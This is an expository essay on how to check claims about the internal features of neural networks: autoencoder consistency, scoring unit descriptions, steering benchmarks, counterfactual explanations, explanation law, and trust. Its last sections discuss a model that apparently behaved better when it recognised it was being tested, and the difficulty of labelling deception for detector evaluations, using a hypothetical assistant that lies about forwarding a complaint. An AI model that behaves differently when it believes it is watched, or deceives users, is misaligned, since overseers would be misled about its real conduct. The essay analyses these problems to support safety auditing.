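Defenders of autoencoders can reply that results from an unreliable method are weak evidence about the network itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports that, with suitable design and training, autoencoders for language models can reach a consistency of about 0.80. This figure is the average similarity between matched features, not the share of features that recur. The average would be 0.80 if, for example, 60% of features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5.

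*Aligned Training* (2026) improves consistency between seeds by tying together the two directions that an autoencoder has for each feature. With the usual training, these directions end up nearly perpendicular for many features. The constraint also almost eliminates features that never fire. These results make it likely that the autoencoder causes much of the variation between seeds.

However, a list can be consistent and still be wrong. In the artificial example of absorption, the wrong answer scored better than the right one, so an autoencoder that always found the best score would make the same mistake every time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that, without further assumptions, rebuilding activations can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. Better training can't supply those assumptions, but experiments that change one feature at a time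 might.

Another reply is to use neurons as the units, since they are part of the network and don't depend on an autoencoder's seed. The case for this is good where a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. But choosing neurons only settles how to divide up the activations. The XOR interpretations all used neurons, and they still gave thousands of different answers about what those neurons computed.

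### Maps at different scales

A network may have more than one correct set of concepts, just as a road map and a geological map of the same valley can both be correct but serve different purposes. Paulo and Belrose treat an autoencoder's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the number of features to suit the task.

This is convincing for features that split. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, and it is fine to have either these two features or one that covers both. The six-entry and nine-entry lists of coloured shapes could also both be useful, although perhaps only one matches how the network computes.

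Even if a network has no single correct set of concepts, a feature's label can still be wrong because of absorption, in which a narrower feature takes over some of the cases a broader one appears to cover. A map may leave out small villages, but a map meant to show every village is wrong if it omits one. Similarly, if researchers label a feature "starts with S" and it doesn't activate on "short", they need to correct the label. The same would be true of a feature labelled "deception" that didn't activate on one kind of lie because a narrower feature had absorbed it.

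The XOR circuits are a harder case, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. They mention that physicists accept a similar situation, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. As with Quine's rabbit, competing explanations that always made the same predictions would be harmless, but researchers of large models can check only a small sample of inputs and changes to the activations, so they can't be sure that the explanations always agree.

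### A network with known concepts

The most direct way to make progress would be a blind test of competing methods on a network whose concepts the organisers already know. The methods could include several kinds of autoencoder, each trained with many random seeds, as well as methods that interpret neurons. The network should have general and narrow concepts that occur together, because autoencoders are known to fail in that case. The organisers should also include a copy of the network with random weights, and give a lower score to any method that reports learned concepts in it.

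Building such a network is difficult. Training it on data made from known concepts doesn't tell researchers how the network represents those concepts. They would know this if they set the weights by hand, but the network may then be much tidier than a trained one. Sun and Toneva's technique for generating test models is a possible compromise. It produced 100 variants of each hand-written network, with different designs and weights, but every variant had to keep the same algorithm.

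If one method recovered the known concepts across many such networks and seeds, the disagreements so far would seem to come from faults in the tools, and researchers would have reason to trust that method's list for a language model. If every method failed, better tools might still succeed. The best evidence that a network can lack a single correct set of concepts would be if several methods returned different lists, one of them the known concepts, and every list predicted the effect of every change the organisers could make.

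## Whether a description predicts what a unit does

Researchers can test what a description predicts without settling whether a network has one correct set of concepts. If a unit stands for bicycles, it should fire on pictures of bicycles and not on other pictures. Raising its activation should make the network behave more as if it had been shown a bicycle. Many descriptions that look convincing fail at least one of these tests, and those that do well are mostly a small selection from many candidates.

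### Counting hits and misses

Suppose researchers test the description "bicycles" on 1,000 images, 200 of which show a bicycle. The unit fires on 50 images, 40 of which show a bicycle.

| | Bicycle | No bicycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Unit stays silent | 160 | 790 | 950 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the unit's firings that fit the description, which is 40/50 = 0.8. Recall is the share of the fitting images on which the unit fires, which is 40/200 = 0.2. The F1 score combines the two:

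2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32

The ordinary average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5, but F1 is closer to the lower number. Counting correct predictions would be more misleading, because the description gets 83% of the 1,000 images right, while always predicting that the unit doesn't fire would get 95% right.

People often describe a unit after looking only at the images that activate it most. If the top ten all show bicycles, "bicycles" will seem a perfect description, even though the top ten can't include any of the 160 bicycles that the unit didn't fire on, and will also miss the ten false alarms if those were weak. The unit might respond only to racing bicycles seen from the side, and the top ten could fit that description equally well. If 45 images fit this narrower description, including the same 40 that the unit fired on, recall rises to 40/45,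 or 0.89, and F1 rises to 0.84.

The scores also depend on how common bicycles are in the test images. The unit fired on 10 of the 800 images without a bicycle, or 1.25%. In a collection of a million images with only 1,000 bicycles, the same rates would give 200 correct firings and about 12,500 false ones. F1 would drop to about 0.03, although the unit hadn't changed. An F1 score therefore means little unless researchers say what they tested the unit on.

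### Descriptions that change with the data

A description can also depend on which texts the researchers happened to look at. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an older Google language model. They took one neuron at a time and found the sentences that activated it most in each of four collections of text. For neuron 221 in the last layer, three of the collections suggested three different descriptions:

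| Collection | What the strongest sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that activated a neuron most strongly or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets but only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were real. But each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections, and randomly chosen directions gave patterns just as often as neurons did.

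Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They attribute it partly to BERT giving similar activations to similar sentences, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be close together and share a topic or form. The four collections also occupy different regions of the activation space, so each has its own group of similar sentences. A direction can look meaningful for this reason alone, much as features of networks with random weights were easy to describe.

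Neuron 221 may still have a single meaning despite the illusion. Someone may find what songs, dates and pockets have in common, as Cammarata did for cats and cars, and could then test the new description on a fifth collection.

### Confident descriptions that fail

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 under the 2023 method, roughly the top 0.6%. For each neuron, they had another model write sentences containing words that fit the description. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those words fit the description.

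The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the words that activated them fit. By the definitions above, recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50. The paper swaps the two names because it treats the description, not the neuron, as the predictor. The average F1 was 0.56 either way, compared with 0 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. So the descriptions were informative but unreliable. For example, the neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but missed "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

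Inaccurate descriptions could score well in 2023 because the test used only ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but not on "2001", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the test texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance that at least one of the five random texts will is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score.

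Later methods produced better descriptions but kept much of this weakness. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in a Llama 3.1 model by generating many candidates for each and keeping the one that scored best. On a sample of 100 neurons, their descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert's. But the researchers tested each description on 20 strongly activating texts and only five random ones. They also found "bible" neurons that fired on texts with no connection to the Bible.

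The score also depends on which model reads the description. When Choi and colleagues replaced the model they had trained to predict activations with an ordinary model, the average score for the same descriptions fell from 0.61 to 0.38. They acknowledge that the trained model might have learned to use wording in ways that people wouldn't. A high score from such a model therefore doesn't guarantee that a person could predict activations equally well from the same description.

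### What triggers a unit and what it causes

Even a description with perfect precision and recall covers only what makes the unit fire. The 2023 study of GPT-2 XL also tested what the neurons cause, using swaps like those in causal abstraction. If a group of neurons stands for years, copying its activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations matched the concept did much better, so the concepts had an effect somewhere in the model. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, but that is weak evidence against any one description, since a neuron can detect years without controlling the answer by itself.

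*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of describing the same unit. A trigger description is based on the texts that activate the unit, while an effect description is based on the words the unit makes more likely. Researchers can find those words with the logit lens or by raising the unit's activation and watching the output.

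The researchers tested both kinds of description in two ways. To test whether a description predicted what activates a unit, they had a model use it to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. To test whether it predicted the unit's effects, they raised the unit's activation while the model being studied wrote some texts, then did the same with two other units. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

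Trigger descriptions usually did better on the first test and effect descriptions on the second, often by a wide margin. Combining the two generally worked best. For instance, one feature fires on texts about business and competition and promotes words related to war. Neither description explains much alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers then examined 100 autoencoder features whose two descriptions had both passed:

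| How the two descriptions compare | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They say much the same thing | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The effect description is a broader version of the trigger description | 23% |
| They have no clear connection | 13% |

So a description of what triggers a feature can be correct and still predict poorly what the feature does. The test for triggers was also lenient. The bicycle unit would probably pass it because it fires on 20% of bicycles and 1.25% of other images, even though it misses most bicycles.

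Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that a feature that seems never to fire may just not have been tested on the right texts. They took 1,850 features that a public database listed as inactive and wrote new texts using the words that each feature promotes. These texts made 62% of the features from one part of the model fire, and 9% of those from another part.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured triggers and effects separately for thousands of features in two Gemma 2 models. They started with the 20 words that each feature's direction most promotes according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest triggers that are among these words. For the output score, they raised the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this increased

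(1 − r/N) × p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 words, r is its rank and N is the number of words in the vocabulary. For a likely word r/N is close to 0, so the score is roughly the increase in the word's probability.

Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were mostly high in early layers, and output scores in late ones. One early feature fires on "primary", but raising it didn't make the model write about primary things. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature for hair had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. When the researchers raised it by a suitable amount, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess.

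The hair feature's input score of 0 means only that its strongest triggers aren't the words it promotes. The feature might still have recognisable triggers, such as words that often come before "hair", and a good description of them wouldn't need to mention hair.

### AxBench and the choice of features

*AxBench* (2025) compares ways of steering a model towards a named concept. The model answers ordinary instructions while researchers steer it, and a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is

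3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0. A model that answers every question with "hair hair hair" therefore scores 0 overall, even though its answers mention hair.

The benchmark's original results were bad for autoencoders. Arad and colleagues suspected that the problem was partly the choice of features, since researchers usually choose a feature by a description of its triggers. They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only features with a high output score:

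| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Direction computed from labelled examples | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder feature, repeated test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder feature, repeated test, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

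They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the original results. But their unfiltered features also did better than the original ones, possibly because their instructions were different or the judge is inconsistent. Compared with their own unfiltered results, filtering multiplied the score by only about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter, and those may be harder to steer towards.

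More recent work suggests that trigger descriptions can predict effects if researchers choose them strictly enough. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A feature counted as predicting the tag "baseball" for a post if it fired on a large enough share of the post's tokens. They scored these predictions against the real tags with a version of F1 that treats every tag as equally common. They assumed that each tag applied to one post in 1,000, so false alarms lowered the score sharply. They also required a minimum output score and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

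Steering with these features came close to LoRA on the benchmark for several of the websites, though prompting still did better. Dropping the output score made surprisingly little difference. Features that matched a tag well usually also made the model write about it, even though the F1 score measured only when they fired.

This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who concluded that a feature's triggers reveal little about how well it steers. But they measured whether individual words matched, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen measured whether a feature followed the topic of a whole post. A feature that fires throughout posts about baseball is more likely to represent the topic than one that fires on the word "primary". Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the best matches from a huge number of possible pairs, so their results show that some features have labels that predict both triggers and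 effects, but not that most do. Being able to choose concepts that their features matched well also gave them an advantage over methods that must steer towards whatever concept the benchmark names.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that using only the features with the highest statistical scores for a concept was not the best way to steer a model. Its analysis suggests adding related features that may have split off from the same concept. If "baseball" is spread over several features, that label can be roughly right for each of them even though each covers only part of the concept.

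### When the name comes first

Researchers can also start with a name and, as with a probe, use labelled prompts to find a direction that matches it, called a concept vector. The simplest method takes the average activations for prompts with the concept and subtracts the average for prompts without it. The benchmark's direction from labelled examples is computed this way.

As with truth directions, the vector can pick up anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts. Suppose one activation rises by 2 when a text is fearful, and another rises by 1 when the writer uses "I". If all the fearful prompts use "I" and none of the calm ones do, the vector is (2, 1). The calm sentence "I had soup for lunch" has activations (0, 1), so it scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 on the supposed fear vector. If the calm prompts had also used "I", the vector would have been (2, 0) and the sentence would have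 scored 0.

Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues built vectors for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas, in *Toward Universal Steering and Monitoring of AI Models* (*Science*, 2026). For each concept, they trained a predictor at every layer to tell labelled prompts apart, then extracted the direction that most affected its predictions. Adding these directions to the activations steered models towards many of the concepts.

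Successful steering is good evidence that a vector can have the effect its name suggests, but weaker evidence about which concepts the model uses without steering. A vector for a fear of buttons could work by combining a direction for fear with one for buttons, even if the model never represents that fear as a single concept. The researchers wrote the training prompts to fit the name, so the name describes the prompts. To show that it also describes the vector, they would have to test the vector on texts that separate the concept from features that happened to accompany it in the prompts. For example, if the prompts about fear were all first-person diary entries, they could use a calm diary entry or a third-person story about someone terrified.

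Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are networks with named concepts built in. In a model that identifies birds, the first part might estimate whether the bird has black wings or a curved beak, and the second part names the species using only those estimates. A person who sees that the model has misjudged the wings can correct the estimate and get a better answer.

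However, the estimates can carry information that their names don't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the model estimates no other concept. If the first part could output only yes or no, the second part could not distinguish the species. But if the first part gives "black wings" a probability of 0.99 for one species and 0.90 for the other, the second part can distinguish them every time.

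If we count any probability above ½ as a yes, "black wings" has perfect precision and recall here. But the description leaves out that the model uses the exact probability to distinguish the two birds. If someone sees the 0.90, knows that the wings are black and corrects it to 1, the model will name the wrong species. Rounding all the probabilities to 0 or 1 would expose the problem, because the model could no longer tell the birds apart.

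Leakage also occurs in trained models. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found that learned concepts encoded more information than their names described, and that the obvious remedies didn't fully work. The same year, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found that the parts of an image that affected each concept didn't correspond to anything meaningful. A unit trained to match a name may therefore also represent things the name doesn't cover.

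### How accurate a description has to be

No F1 threshold can establish that a description states a unit's meaning, partly because the score changes with the data. People also apply ordinary words differently, which limits how well a description in those words can predict what the unit does.

A reasonable standard is that someone who knows only the description can predict when the unit fires, and roughly how strongly, on data from a source that nobody consulted when writing the description. They should also be able to predict how the model's output changes when researchers raise or lower the unit's activation within its normal range. Their predictions should be about as reliable as people's agreement on how to apply the description's words, and the remaining errors shouldn't follow a pattern that a few more words could describe.

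"Bicycles" fails this standard because the unit doesn't respond to most bicycles. "Racing bicycles seen from the side" is much better, but whether it is good enough depends on the ten false alarms. If they are all pictures of spectacles, the description is missing something, but if they have nothing in common, it may be close to the best possible description in words. "Black wings" fails despite its perfect F1 because it doesn't predict the difference between 0.90 and 0.99.

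GPT-4's descriptions of units in GPT-2 XL fall well short of predicting what the units do, with an average F1 of 0.56 even for the most confident descriptions. The best features in Jørgensen and Hansen's study come closer, since their labels partly predict both what triggers the features and what effects they have. But the researchers chose the steering strength that gave each feature the best score, so we can't tell from the results what the features do at normal strengths.

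Even a description that passes every test can be wrong in rare cases. If a unit behaves as predicted on 3,000 randomly chosen texts, researchers can be about 95% confident that it will behave differently on fewer than one text in 1,000. If the model processes a million similar texts a day, the description could still be wrong for up to 1,000 of them.

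## What explanations and trust lose when meanings cannot be stated

Someone who is refused a loan wants to know why and what she could change, and probably doesn't care what the units of the bank's model mean. In 2018, Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed answering her questions with counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would have changed the result. Finding that change doesn't require looking inside the model. In one of their examples, an applicant who earns £30,000 is told that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000.

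A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for a model to give a different answer. Browne and Swift (2020) pointed out in *Semantics and explanation* that researchers had used the same calculation since 2014 to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a model give a confident wrong answer. If one calculation produces both, an explanation must get its value from what the changed numbers mean, so those meanings still need to be stated.

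### One calculation for explaining and fooling

Suppose a model f gives the result y for an input x. To find a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example, we look for another input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

where y′ is the result we want instead and d measures the size of the change.

Take a made-up loan model that gives two points for every £1,000 of income and 15 points for every pet, and approves anyone with at least 90 points. An applicant with £30,000 and no pets has 60 points. She could reach 90 with £15,000 more income or with two pets, and the answer she gets depends on how d compares pounds with pets:

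| Change | New score | Size if a pet counts as £1,000 | Size if a pet counts as £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 more income | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Two more pets | 90 | 2 | 20 |

Both answers are true of the model, but the one about pets also gives applicants a way to cheat. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes an applicant who gets a loan by falsely claiming to have two pets. We can see what is wrong with this because we know what pets are. An honest applicant who learned that the model counts pets would have good reason to complain.

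A correct account of what would have changed an image classifier's answer can still be useless to a person. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products. It answers "car" if the total is positive and "building" if it is negative. A photograph of a building scores −1. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, we raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and lower every other pixel by the same amount. The score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, so the classifier now answers "car", although the photograph looks almost the same. A person can't learn from this list of 10,000 changes why the classifier first answered "building".

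Wachter and colleagues knew that explanations and adversarial examples overlap, and gave two reasons not to worry. Adversarial examples usually make tiny changes to many numbers, whereas a good explanation changes only a few, and images altered this way wouldn't occur naturally. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a classifier. Altered images can also still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

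Freiesleben sees a more basic difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, since an adversarial example has to make the model wrong. A classifier of handwritten digits that never made mistakes would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. We could still look for the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 9, but the classifier would be right to call the result a 9. This seems correct, but we can only call a classifier wrong about a 9 if we already know what counts as one. Freiesleben agrees that the difference is ultimately about meaning.

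He also points out that people can understand some counterfactuals for images without names for the model's concepts. For example, a picture of the 5 closest to a handwritten 6 shows that the line at the lower left matters. The viewer supplies the meaning because she knows what the digits look like.

Changes that seem meaningless to people may still reflect concepts the model uses. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples rely on patterns that help predict the right label but that people don't use. If so, the brightness changes could be a good explanation in terms of concepts that people have no words for.

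Browne and Swift suggest explaining a classifier's answer through internal units instead of pixels. They imagine a classifier that answers "building" because a neuron for hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and that would have answered "car" if the activation had been 0.87. A person can understand this explanation, but if the neuron responds to anything round, the word "hubcaps" makes it misleading even though both numbers are right. Descriptions of neurons have often failed tests of whether they match what the neurons respond to.

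Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)* goes further and concludes that neural networks can never provide an explanation. It argues that infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could produce the same activation, so nobody can work out from the result which combination did. This doesn't follow, because anyone with full access to a network can look up the inputs and weights behind an activation, although what they mean is a separate question. Similarly, a receipt shows what was in a £12 shopping basket even though countless other baskets would cost the same.

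### What the law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit firm told her little more than that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. An Austrian court ruled that this explanation was not enough.

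Another court then had to decide what information the firm had to give her. The court's expert wanted the firm to provide her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), just communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is a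 counterfactual explanation. If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Under the ruling, someone can have the exact formula and still lack an explanation. The ruling doesn't require companies to state what internal units mean, and for ordinary credit scoring they may not need to, because inputs such as age and address already have names. But suppose a company scored a video interview. The smallest change that would have altered the result might be a pattern of pixels, and to give a useful explanation, someone would have to work out what the model had picked up from the video.

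A counterfactual explanation can mislead even when its inputs have names, if it includes unnecessary changes. Freiesleben discusses an explanation that changes the applicant's sex along with something else. A woman told that a man earning £45,000 would have got the loan may conclude that her sex counted against her, even if a higher income alone would have been enough.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, people can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. The right covers systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, but not AI used as a safety component in infrastructure such as road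 traffic or the water supply.

This right, in Article 86 of the AI Act, appears to apply already, but it may have little practical effect until the rules for classifying systems in these areas as high-risk also apply. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and under the amended *Article 113*, Article 86 isn't among the rules postponed by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the classification rules don't apply until 2 December 2027.

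### Warranted trust

Developers often hope explanations will make people trust AI, but a convincing explanation could also make people trust a bad model. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues define when trust is warranted in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A person trusts a model to do something specific, such as diagnose a disease correctly, if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy if it can do it. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which means making the model worse could in principle lower her trust.

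This definition suggests an experiment. Suppose doctors follow a model's advice in 80% of cases, and researchers then make the model less accurate without telling them. If the doctors now follow it in only 50% of cases, at least some of their trust was warranted. If they still follow it in 80% of cases because they like how the screen looks, their trust was not warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. A person may understand how the model reasons and find that it reasons as she thinks it should, or she may see it do well in tests that resemble the cases she cares about. Stated meanings matter mostly for the first source. If a description of a unit is wrong, she may approve of reasoning that the model doesn't use.

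Explanations can also help people use a weak model. Suppose a loan model judges 90% of salaried applicants correctly but only 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. The model is right only half the time overall, but someone who knows the pattern can rely on it for salaried applicants. But they could learn this pattern from the test results without knowing anything about the model's internal concepts.

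### Whether explanations improve reliance

Experiments suggest that explanations often make people rely on a model more, whether or not it is right. Jacovi and colleagues cite an interface that made doctors more confident in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. Another study found that even data scientists can develop unwarranted trust.

More recent studies of language models have had similar results. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. In the same year, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

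A made-up example shows why relying more on advice isn't always better. A person receives 100 pieces of advice, and 70 are correct. She makes a good choice when she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice.

| | Right advice she follows | Wrong advice she follows | Good choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 56 + 18 = 74 |
| Explanation makes all advice more convincing | 66 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 66 + 6 = 72 |
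| Explanation helps her check the advice | 66 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 66 + 24 = 90 |

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found evidence for the last case in 2023. In their experiments with mazes, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when they made its answer easier to check. Solving a hard maze takes a while, but you can quickly see whether a path drawn through it crosses a wall.

None of these experiments tested descriptions of internal units, but they suggest that such descriptions would help when they are specific enough to check. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray, and the explanation names a unit that responds to the hospital's label in the corner of the image. A doctor can see that this is a bad reason for the diagnosis. If the explanation instead named a unit for "signs of disease", she would have nothing to check, though she might find it more reassuring.

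She would also have to interpret the words as the developers intended. Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust*, warn that vague explanations could be disastrous when lives are at stake. Their example, which has much lower stakes, is an AI agent that helps people estimate the calories in a meal and labels each ingredient it recognises as a best, good or unsure match. One user could take "good" to mean almost certain and another, slightly better than a guess.

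### When explaining takes too long

An explanation can fail even when both sides are honest and communicate perfectly. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explaining as a search for something that the listener already knows and that the explainer can connect to the new idea. If the explainer knows N concepts, including the one to explain, and the listener shares K of them, the average number of attempts needed to find a shared one is

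N / (K + 1)

With 300 concepts, this takes 100 attempts if they share two concepts and 10 if they share 29. More expertise can therefore make explaining harder if it adds concepts the listener doesn't share.

Neither the explainer nor the listener knows how many concepts they share, so each failed explanation is a reason to expect fewer. Suppose the explainer has ten concepts to try and thinks the listener is equally likely to know five of them or none. Each attempt takes nine minutes, and a successful explanation would save an hour.

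| Attempt | Chance that they share five concepts | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 33% | 19% | 11 minutes |
| 3 | 18% | 11% | 7 minutes |

After two failures, another attempt will probably take more effort than it saves, so it makes sense to stop. If they do share five of the ten concepts, the first two attempts will both fail in 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%, of cases. The listener must then reject the advice or accept it on trust.

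Truong and colleagues proved this result mathematically and didn't test it on people. Real explainers don't choose concepts at random. Someone explaining a loan refusal, for example, would start with income and debts. But the model also makes explaining easier than it really is, because in it every concept the explainer knows connects directly to every other and the listener accepts an explanation of any length.

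The researchers are right that trust is a poor substitute for explanation, though calling it inevitable is too strong. Someone who accepts advice on trust may not be able to adapt it to a new situation. The researchers also warn that language models can give convincing but false explanations, and that people who trust a model because of them may stop asking for real ones.

### Named features in a safety audit

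Auditors want to know whether a model will behave well after release, and some now cite labelled internal features as evidence. Anthropic did this in its September 2025 system card (a report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests, the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the test.

The company's researchers looked for autoencoder features that had become more active on test scenarios during training. Some had labels related to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned tests less often and, in some cases, behaved worse.

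The experiment is good evidence that the features affect the model's behaviour, but its implications for safety depend on what the features mean. If they stand for "this is a test", the model may behave worse when it thinks the situation is real, and its test results may make it look safer than it is. If they stand for "someone here has bad intentions", suppressing them may only have made the model less wary, and it could be as careful after release as it was in the tests.

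The auditors could tell these readings apart by testing the feature on a real phishing email and on a harmless scenario that is obviously staged. A feature for bad intentions should fire on the email, and a feature for tests should fire on the staged scenario. If the feature fires on both, neither label is precise enough to support a conclusion about how the model behaves outside tests.

### Why a deception detector is hard to check

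Many safety researchers would like a detector that reads a model's activations and warns when the model is deceiving someone. To test one, they need examples reliably labeled as deceptive or honest. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers currently lack such examples. Deception depends on what a model believes and what it is trying to do, so anyone who labels an example already has to make a claim about the model's internal state.

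Suppose a customer-service model tells a woman that it has passed on her complaint, but it hasn't. There are several possible reasons:

| What happened inside the model | Is it deception? |
|---|---|
| It represented the complaint as sent | No |
| It produced a common polite phrase without representing whether it was true | Probably not |
| It was playing a dishonest employee because a tester had told it to | Unclear |
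| It represented the complaint as unsent and wanted her to believe otherwise | Yes |

Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. If researchers label 100 false statements as deceptive but only 60 are, a perfect detector of deception will flag those 60 and appear to miss the other 40. A detector that flags every false statement will get a perfect score.

Researchers could get clearer labels by telling a model to lie, but the detector might then learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie, much as the truth direction could track something other than truth. They could also train a model to pursue a secret goal, but its deception might differ internally from deception a model learned on its own. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think the workarounds proposed so far are valuable but not enough on their own.

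A formal definition of deception would only partly help. We could say that a model deceives a user about a claim if it asserts the claim, gives it a probability below 10%, and asserts it to make the user believe it. This rules out honest mistakes, but we would still need a way to identify the model's probabilities and purposes. People might also reject the definition, because they disagree about whether exaggeration and tactful omissions are deceptive.

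### The case for trust without stated meanings

People often trust things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good reason to, because they had seen it work. On this view, people should decide whether to trust an AI model by how well it performs, and don't need to know what its units mean.

Maya Krishnan defended a version of this position in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argued that it is unclear what interpretability is, and that people mostly want it for other ends, such as well-founded results or freedom from discrimination. They can often pursue these ends directly. For instance, to see whether a loan model discriminates against women, auditors can change the sex on thousands of applications and compare the results. They should also compare approval rates between groups, because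 the model could infer sex from other data.

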